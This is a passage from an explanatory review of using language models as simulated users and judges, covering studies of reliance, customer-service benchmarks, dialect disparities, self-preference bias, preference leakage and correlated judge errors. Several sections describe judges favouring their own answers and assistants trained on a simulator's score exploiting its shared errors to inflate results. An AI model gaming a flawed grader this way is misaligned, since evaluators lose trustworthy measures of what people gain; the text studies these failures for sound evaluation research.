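A correlation calculated from a few assistants is also uncertain. Even if Dou and colleagues' 27 group averages were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. For the nine assistants in the document task, the interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so simulated users might rank assistants much as people do, or partly in reverse.

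### The right order with the wrong distances

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found high rank correlations alongside large errors when they used language models to repeat part of an earlier study, Rel-A.I. In that study, 50 people saw questions on five subjects and only the beginning of an AI's answer to each, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. They decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu gave models the same questions with openings such as "I'm certain it's" and recorded each model's probability of choosing to rely on the answer.

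The first three rows of the table average the results over the five subjects. The last two compare all 15 combinations of subject and certainty with the human results.

| | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on answers with strong certainty | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Relied on answers with moderate certainty | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Relied on answers with weak certainty | 9% | 11% | 0.3% |
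| Rank correlation with people | | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Average error | | 22.5 points | 30.9 points |

Both models rank the three levels of certainty correctly. But people were 77 points more likely to rely on an answer worded with strong certainty than on one worded with weak certainty, compared with 32 points for Mistral Small and 35 for Qwen. An evaluator using either model would underestimate the effect of confident wording by more than half.

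The high rank correlations are also less impressive than they look, because certainty affected people so strongly. Wang and Hu tried a rule that ignored the subject and used people's average for each level of certainty. It reached a rank correlation of 0.94, though it had the advantage of using the human results it was predicting.

Differences between subjects were harder for the models to predict. The average error was 8.3 points for Mistral Small and 19.6 for Qwen, both larger than the 4.6 points from assuming that the subject made no difference. When the AI sounded certain, people were 7 points more likely to rely on it for college mathematics than for law. With Qwen as the simulated user, the difference was 53 points.

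Making a simulation more accurate in one respect can make it less accurate in another. In a version where the models stated a decision, Wang and Hu gave Phi-3.5 mini, a smaller model, personas that differed in their knowledge of trivia and their habit of checking answers. The average error in its reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but the error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

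The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones might do better. Rel-A.I. had released only overall percentages, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which opening went with which question. They also disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the paper, which is another reason for an independent replication.

### Customers who cooperate too much

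Two other studies used τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. The assistant handles requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, and a program checks whether it made the correct changes to the company's records. A language model normally plays the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, and then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators as the customers. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

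The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words such as "please", compared with 15% of people's messages. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave details only when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it wrote in full sentences and the conversation took three turns.

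Simulated users also rated the assistant too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had held, its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, and its scores for how human the assistant seemed were higher by 55% of the scale. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic. The assistant succeeded less often with each of four models trained to imitate users or other people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions for the role. One of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

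Telling simulated users to behave more like people had mixed effects. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini, which played the user, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but the assistant's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. The average gap across tasks of different difficulty grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

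### One simulated customer for many kinds of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the assistant had succeeded with a simulated customer. These success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50% by design.

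The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country. The last column gives the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the six levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| U.S., Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| U.S., African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
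| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The overall success rates were fairly close to 50%. The gaps at individual levels of simulated success were larger, but some went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out in the overall rates. With Americans of all ages, the assistant succeeded in 31% of the tasks it had never completed with simulated customers. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with these people.

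Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. So some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true success rate above zero, even with simulated customers.

That can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew their tasks from the same 18. The gap between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after allowing for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. Among Americans aged 55 and over, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 52% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 33%, although the second group had only 22 people. An evaluator who used one simulated customer would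 not have seen this disparity. An informativeness score that uses one kind of simulated reader could also hide which people a reply fails to inform.

The choice of model for the simulated customer also affected the assistant's success rate. On the benchmark's 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the assistant.

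Simulated and human conversations failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They judged the assistant alone responsible for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, and the customer alone responsible for 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few cases where the assistant needed to handle a misunderstanding.

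The two τ-bench studies show that simulated customers give the wrong success rates. Both tested only one assistant with people, so they don't show whether simulated customers would rank several assistants incorrectly.

### Patients who leave things out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to identify a likely medical condition and decide what to do about it. The study used ten medical scenarios and compared participants who had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ with a control group.

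According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues concluded that human users create problems that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions do not predict. When they read 30 of the conversations, they found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

*VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical assistants, describes a likely reason why simulations miss these problems. Simulated patients tend to give an accurate, complete history as soon as the assistant asks. If a real patient leaves out a symptom, the assistant may reply differently, and the evaluator would then be scoring a reply that the real patient never received, even if the simulation matched that patient's prior beliefs perfectly.

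### What an assistant learns from a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, which relies more on the simulation than a single test does. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Judge models scored the simulated conversations, and the training rewarded the assistant for higher scores.

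The researchers then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants side by side while working on a piece of writing. The table shows how the untrained assistant and two of the trained ones performed with each simulator and with people.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-played user (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
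| Score with fine-tuned simulator (0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-played user raised its score with that user by 20 points, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only about half the time. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored almost the same with the role-played user, but people preferred it to the one trained with the role-played user in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

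Neither simulator ranked the three assistants in the wrong order, but both again misjudged the size of the differences, reporting a large improvement where people saw none. The fine-tuned simulator separated the trained assistants better, but it still gave a 12-point gain to the one that people found no better than the original. Some of these extra points may reflect the preferences of the judge models, which had also provided the training scores. The human study covered only writing, so the results may differ for other tasks.

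Making the role-played user more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one in 55% of comparisons. Giving the simulator real opening messages and a persona raised the win rate to 61%, and fine-tuning the simulator on human messages raised it to 68%. A larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but didn't significantly improve the role-played one. Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like human customers, so an evaluator can't assume that the newest model is the best stand-in for a person.

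### Why agreement on ratings is not agreement on informativeness

None of these studies compared people's beliefs before and after a reply. Simulated users could match people's ratings exactly and still give the wrong informativeness score. Suppose the nurse and her neighbour both give the reply about antibiotics 9 out of 10 because it is clear and friendly. A simulation might give the same ratings but have both readers' belief rise from 98% to 99%. It would then calculate the neighbour's KL divergence as 0.005 bits instead of 1.41.

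Task success is even less closely related to what users believe. A customer can return an air purifier without learning anything, and a customer whose request breaks the rules may learn why the company refused it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, task success often didn't match people's opinions of the conversation either. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that the program passed. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were also nearly the same for conversations that the program passed and those it failed. A simulator that reproduced the program's results exactly would therefore reveal little about what people thought of the assistant, and even less about what they learned from it.

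In tutoring, Dou and colleagues recorded an outcome closer to learning, whether each student reached the correct answer. They measured how well simulated students' results matched those of the people they represented, where 1 is a perfect match and coin flips would score about 0.5. The simulator that did best on ratings scored 0.67 on this measure. A correct answer also doesn't show that the assistant taught the student anything, since some students could have solved the problem alone.

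The reliance decisions that Wang and Hu studied have the same limitation, because someone who relies on an answer may have just learned it or may have already known it.

Some research on beliefs comes closer but leaves out part of the test. Abdulhai and colleagues' belief misalignment score agreed well with people's ratings of deception, but it measured the beliefs of simulated listeners. Pohl and colleagues measured how people's beliefs changed, but only after a single set of comments, and they didn't compare assistants.

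KnowSim comes closest to a full test because its simulated users learn during the conversation and its check compared whole assistants. Its 73–74% agreement with people about the winner is about what a rank correlation of 0.7 would give, but it excludes pairs where people's results were close. It also doesn't measure agreement about how much better the winner was.

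## What goes wrong when one model both simulates the prior and judges the reply?

An evaluation with simulated users gives language models up to three roles. The *simulator* plays the user and states what that user believed before reading the reply. The *assistant under test* writes the reply. The *judge* grades the reply or checks whether the simulated user is realistic. Using one strong model for two of these roles is convenient, and sometimes the same model fills all three.

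*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, requires the simulator, the judge and the assistants under test to come from different model families. In its experiments, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro both played the users and served as the main judge, and a version of it was also among the 17 assistants under test. The benchmark's developers point out that the simulator's prompt contained a persona and not the scoring criteria, but a model given a different prompt still has the same beliefs about what people know. They also repeated the grading with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was another of the 17 assistants.

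### A wrong prior that the judge confirms

Suppose one reply tells users that antibiotics don't kill viruses (claim A), and another tells them that many people keep leftover antibiotics at home (claim B). Both claims are true. In this made-up example, people start out only 50% sure of claim A, but 90% sure of claim B because they have seen their own bathroom cabinets. The simulator instead assigns 90% to claim A and 50% to claim B, because textbooks repeat claim A and few texts mention claim B. After reading the replies, both real and simulated users are 95% sure of each claim.

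For claim A, the KL divergence from people's prior to their posterior is

$$0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.50}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.50}=0.71\text{ bits}.$$

Replacing 0.50 with the simulated prior of 0.90 reduces this to 0.02 bits. For claim B, the two figures swap.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| People's prior | 50% | 90% |
| Simulated prior | 90% | 50% |
| Posterior | 95% | 95% |
| True gain (KL divergence from people's prior) | 0.71 bits | 0.02 bits |
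| Scored gain (KL divergence from simulated prior) | 0.02 bits | 0.71 bits |

The score ranks the two replies in the wrong order. The average over both replies is correct, at 0.37 bits, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The error on claim A is an example of excess knowledge, like that of Pew's digital twins.

An evaluator might ask a judge model whether 90% is a realistic prior for claim A, or which of the two replies told the user more. If the judge is the same model as the simulator, it also overestimates how many people already know claim A, so it will rate the 90% as realistic and choose the reply about claim B. The simulated prior, the check on it and the direct comparison of the replies then all agree because of the same error.

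This can be written more generally. Let $h$ be people's real prior, $b$ the simulator's error and $b'$ the judge's error. The simulator gives $h+b$ and the judge expects $h+b'$. Without human data, the evaluator can observe only the difference between them,

$$(h+b)-(h+b')=b-b'.$$

If one model is both simulator and judge and makes the same error in each role, the difference between the two is zero, however large the error is. A judge with accurate beliefs about people would have differed from the simulator by 40 percentage points on each claim.

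A score is *circular* when one model's beliefs determine both the baseline and the verdict, so the score can't expose that model's errors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists circularity first among 13 faults it describes for researchers who test search systems. Others include using the same model in the system and in its evaluation, judges' preference for text from their own model, and loss of variety when all judges are alike. Another fault is to trust a judge because it ranks systems as people do. The paper cites research on conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly, while agreement on individual ratings was between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on the measure. Similarly, the judge in the worked example could rank several assistants correctly and still be wrong about both claims.

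### Are such verdicts circular by construction?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that using one language model to justify another's claims is circular by construction, and that better models can't solve the problem. In their view, a claim has support only if sound inferences connect it to observations. A sensor or a database can supply an observation, but a language model's output is only another claim. Many AI systems store that output in the same form as a sensor reading and treat it as evidence, which they call *semantic laundering*.

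The main theorem has three assumptions. The system treats its own claims and its tools' output as interchangeable. It accepts any tool's output as an observation, even if the tool is a language model. And claims written by a language model can affect which claims the system accepts. Such claims therefore help establish their own standing. Replacing the second model with a stronger one doesn't help, because the stronger model also produces claims rather than observations.

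The argument applies directly to simulated priors. The formula for KL divergence takes a prior, $p$, and gives the same kind of result whether $p$ came from a person or a model. Someone who reads the score of 0.71 bits for claim B can't tell that no person held the prior used to compute it.

The paper reports no experiments, and its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. It also doesn't show that circular verdicts are false. A simulated prior of 20% for the neighbour who wants antibiotics may be right, but a second opinion from a language model would not be independent evidence for it. Under the paper's definition, new observations add support, so comparing some of the simulated priors with real people's answers would remove the circularity. The argument also treats all pairs of language models alike, but the risk depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

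### Judges that favour their own answers

A different problem arises when the judge and the assistant under test are the same model, because the judge may favor its own replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this *self-preference* using 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Since all eight models ranked the same answers, a model did not score higher on self-preference just for writing good ones.

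All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges ranked answers without scoring criteria. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names did little to prevent it. Judges also placed answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes the judges' own answers.

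The direction of the bias can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, presumably because it marked every answer strictly. A model that correctly preferred its own answer while seven other models were wrong would also appear biased in its rankings. The researchers had not finished the physicians' review, so it isn't yet known how many of the favourable rankings were mistaken.

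Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had eight models choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

Wataoka and colleagues then examined *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, based on the average surprisal of its words. Four of the six openly available models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. In those four, the tendency was similar whether the judge or another model had written the answer. A judge may therefore favour its own text because that text is familiar. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, so they did not test this explanation on it.

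### Bias or better answers?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this using maths, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. More capable judges preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was usually justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

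But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model rarely made mistakes on these problems. So the defence that self-preference reflects real quality holds when the judge is usually right about what it is judging. Skill at maths doesn't show that a model knows what people believe. In the antibiotics example, the model is wrong about people's beliefs, so the 86% figure is more relevant than the 97%.

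Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a different objection. A judge that fails to solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right answer, regardless of who wrote the wrong one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and recorded how strongly the judge preferred it to the correct one. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Only 51% of the earlier results they re-examined remained statistically significant.

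The remaining bias was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being better than the correct ones, 19 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. On the maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues' objection gives good reason to doubt that judges favour text because they wrote it. It is less reassuring about the grades, since a judge that accepts everyone's wrong answers is still a poor judge. The results were also similar when the researchers used only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge. That fits a judge that accepts its own mistakes no matter who wrote the answer, which is the fault that makes circularity harmful.

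### How training data connects the roles

A judge that isn't under test may still not be independent, because the assistant may have learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, the "students", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students against each other.

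The *preference leakage score* measures how much a judge favours the student trained on its answers. For each student, the researchers averaged the two judges' win rates and calculated how far the related judge's win rate was above that average, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 12/50, or 24%.

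The score was 23.6% for the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Writer of the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
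| A model from an older or newer series by the same company | 2.8% |

Leakage does not always occur. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student. The training method also matters. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating their full answers. It was slightly negative when the students only saw examples in the prompt.

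The judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at recognizing their students' writing. But a small classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three large models had trained a student, so the answers carried traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for one pair of models from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score compares judges with each other, not with people, so it shows that their preferences differ but not whose are right. Leakage is still a practical problem for evaluators because developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

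### The same familiarity can raise or lower a score

The simulated user can also run on the same model as the assistant being tested. An assistant tends to say what its underlying model rates as likely, and a simulated user built on that model may already believe it. The reply would then appear to contain nothing new. Another company's assistant could score higher by saying things this model rates as unlikely, even if people already know them.

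Familiarity therefore has opposite effects on two kinds of score. If Wataoka and colleagues' explanation is right, a judge gives a higher grade to a reply that resembles its own writing. But if the same model supplies the prior, it may assign the reply's claims a low surprisal because they are familiar. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured both effects together. It suggests that the bias could raise or lower a score, so an evaluator can't correct for it by deducting a standard amount from related assistants. The two effects also won't reliably cancel out, because perplexity depends on wording while the prior depends on the claim, so a familiar claim in unusual words could score low on both measures.

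Differences between model families may also shrink when the simulator doesn't stay in its role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes earlier research in which models told to play users slipped back into acting like assistants and wrote long, polite explanations. The simulator can also affect the assistant's replies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared real and simulated users, assistants' replies to simulated users were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated, partly because simulated users wrote differently from people. An evaluator might then score replies of a kind that people rarely receive.

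Replacing only the judge would leave the simulated user's influence in the transcript. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore replaced both and reran the conversations. Each row below shows how often the three agents passed when one model acted as both the simulated user and the judge. A conversation task counts as passed only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts.

| Simulated user and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
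|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first every time, so its first place didn't depend on having a Claude model as user and judge, but the order of the other two changed. When GPT-5.4 took over both roles, its result fell by 13.1 points, while the other two fell by 25.0 on average. When Gemini took over, its result fell by 7.9 points, slightly more than the 5.2 points that each of the others lost. The developers conclude that using a user and judge from an agent's own family helps some agents and hurts others, relative to the rest.

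The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because all nine percentages are consistent with a set of only 38 tasks. If there were 38 tasks, Gemini lost three under its own model while the others lost two each, and Claude's 2.6-point lead under its own model was a single task. GPT-5.4's relative advantage is larger, but the comparison included no people, so it doesn't show which version of the simulated user and judge was more accurate.

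### How much a second model helps

An evaluator could use two simulators and average their priors. The benefit depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2r\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{1+r}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

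Averaging two simulators' estimates removes half of the error variance if their errors are unrelated, and none if the correlation $r$ between their errors is 1. This applies to errors that vary from claim to claim. If both simulators also overestimate every prior by 10 points, the average will still be 10 points too high.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, provides realistic values of $r$ for judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they came from different ones. If two simulators' errors were this correlated, averaging them would leave 77% of the error variance at $r = 0.53$ and 67% at $r = 0.34$. Adding a second model would therefore help, especially one from another family, but most of the error variance would remain.

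With $n$ models, the average keeps a share of $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, which never falls below $r$ however many models the evaluator adds. The same reasoning gives the number of independent models that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The 21 judges in SynthAVE, some of which were the same model with different prompts, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Two other studies found similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

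| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

More capable models may be less independent of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer,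 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but it still distorts evaluations. Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers as the answer key in place of the correct ones. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

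Even a different kind of judge can share these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and models built for making decisions. The study could not determine how much of the correlation came from similar training and how much came from unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters. If a human label is wrong, judges that are right will all appear to make the same error.

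Replacing the judge is still a useful check. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate how well users' messages matched their personas, then repeated the test with GPT-5.6. The average score for real people's messages fell from 0.89 to 0.82, so its level depended on the judge. With both judges, prompted simulators scored higher than real people. Changing the judge can expose an unreliable result, but it can't rule out an error that both judges share.

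### Which shared errors cancel out

The correlations above come from judges' verdicts and answers to test questions. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured errors in simulated survey answers, which are closer to simulated priors. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share who chose each answer with real survey results. Averaging the six models' estimates left 58% of the error variance, whereas independent errors would have left about 17%.

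An error that simulators share moves all their estimates in the same direction and leaves the disagreement between them unchanged. An evaluator who has no human data and uses disagreement as a warning sign can therefore miss it. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points. When a wrong estimate for a single country was paired with a correct one, the wrong one showed more disagreement in 71% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%.

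The warning works better for differences because some shared errors cancel out. If the models overestimate agreement with a claim by 15 points in both Germany and Japan, the difference between the two countries is still correct. About 65% of the shared error was constant across countries and so canceled out. The rest of the error remained, so the average error fell only from 19.9 points for single countries to 16.6 for differences. Of the differences that Zerhoudi could clearly classify as right or wrong, 64% were wrong.

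The argument that a constant error leaves rankings intact holds only for some comparisons. When an evaluator compares two groups on the same claim, adding the same number of percentage points to both priors doesn't change which group has the higher prior, but it can change the difference in surprisal. With priors of 20% and 80%, the surprisals differ by 2.0 bits. If the simulator adds 10 points to both priors, the surprisals differ by 1.6 bits.

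When an evaluator compares two assistants' replies on the same claim, the choice of score matters. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the posteriors after the two replies, the difference between their gains in accuracy is

$$\big[(p-y)^2-(q_1-y)^2\big]-\big[(p-y)^2-(q_2-y)^2\big]=(q_2-y)^2-(q_1-y)^2.$$

The prior $p$ disappears, so a wrong prior can't change the ranking as long as the posteriors are right. But a simulated reader's posterior usually depends on its prior, so this protection is strongest when the evaluator measures the posteriors in people.

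With KL divergence, however, a wrong simulated prior can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose one reply leaves people 95% sure of claim A and another leaves them 80% sure. The first scores higher when measured from their real prior of 50% (0.71 bits against 0.28). But the second scores higher when measured from a simulated prior of 90% (0.06 bits against 0.02), because it seems to have lowered their belief by 10 points.

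The argument fails when the replies concern different claims and the simulator's error differs from claim to claim. In the example of claims A and B, the error was +40 points for one and −40 for the other. Zerhoudi's results don't suggest that such errors cancel out, because the constant part of the error was the same across countries for a given question, but not across questions.

### When the score becomes a reward

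Developers can also use the score as a reward to train the assistant. If a reply has room for only one of the two claims, the assistant learns to choose claim B. With a judge that shares the simulator's beliefs, the scored gain then rises from 0.02 to 0.71 bits, while people's actual gain falls from 0.71 to 0.02 bits.

Training can also exploit errors that would average out in a test. Suppose people are 70% sure of each of 100 true claims. The simulated prior is correct on average, but it is 50% for half of the claims and 90% for the others. Each claim has a surprisal of 0.51 bits for people, and the simulated average over all 100 is fairly close, at 0.58. An assistant trained to maximize simulated surprisal would learn to use only the claims with a 50% simulated prior, and its average score would be 1 bit, nearly twice the true figure. Training turns random errors into a consistent bias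 because it selects the claims on which the simulator most underestimates what people know.

Dietz and colleagues showed a similar effect without training. They took search systems from a 2024 research competition and reordered their results with Umbrela, a tool that has a language model rate how relevant each document is. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But when Umbrela also scored those results, its scores and the human assessors' scores put 18% of system pairs in opposite order, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

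Training can inflate a score in the same way. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-played user, and it scored higher with that user, but people saw no improvement. Adding a second judge to the reward makes it harder for the assistant to exploit one model's mistakes, but it can still gain from mistakes that both judges make. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. They warn that some bias may remain because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. In the example, a reserved model trained on the same textbooks might also estimate that people are 90% sure that antibiotics don't kill viruses.

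## How can simulated priors be corrected or checked with human data?

If the simulator and the judge share an error, an evaluator can find it only by comparing simulated beliefs with real people's. Instead of running a full survey, the evaluator can measure only the priors and simulate the rest, or use a small human sample to correct a large simulation. Cheaper checks need few people or none, but they detect fewer kinds of error.

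### Measuring the prior and simulating the update

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe and give each answer to a simulated user as its starting belief. The priors then no longer reflect too much knowledge, too little disagreement or exaggerated differences between groups. This method also saves money when testing many assistants, because one group of people can supply the priors for all of them, while a fully human test needs new readers for each assistant.

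When the priors come from people, surprisal no longer depends on the simulation, but KL divergence and the gain in accuracy still depend on how the simulated user reacts. Pohl and colleagues found that starting from people's true stances removed most of the bias in average final stances, though the errors for individuals remained large. This approach also requires asking people again for each new claim.

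### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of adults know that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. In a simulation of 10,000 people, 98% know it. The evaluator also asks 100 real people and simulates each of them. Of the real people, 52% know the fact, compared with 97% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is therefore 45 points too high in this paired sample, and the evaluator subtracts that error from the large simulation:

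$$0.98 + (0.52 - 0.97) = 0.53.$$

The 98% and 52% are Pew's figures for its digital twins and real adults, and the rest of the example is made up.

This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $y_j$ be the answer of person $j$ in the paired sample of $n$ people, and $\hat y_j$ the answer of that person's simulated counterpart. With $N$ further simulated people, the estimate is

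$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

The first term is the average of the simulated answers, and the second is the average gap between real and simulated answers. Because the second term measures the simulation's error, the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works. The people with both real and simulated answers must be a random sample of the population. Their real answers must stay out of the simulator's training and prompts, or the gap will look too small.

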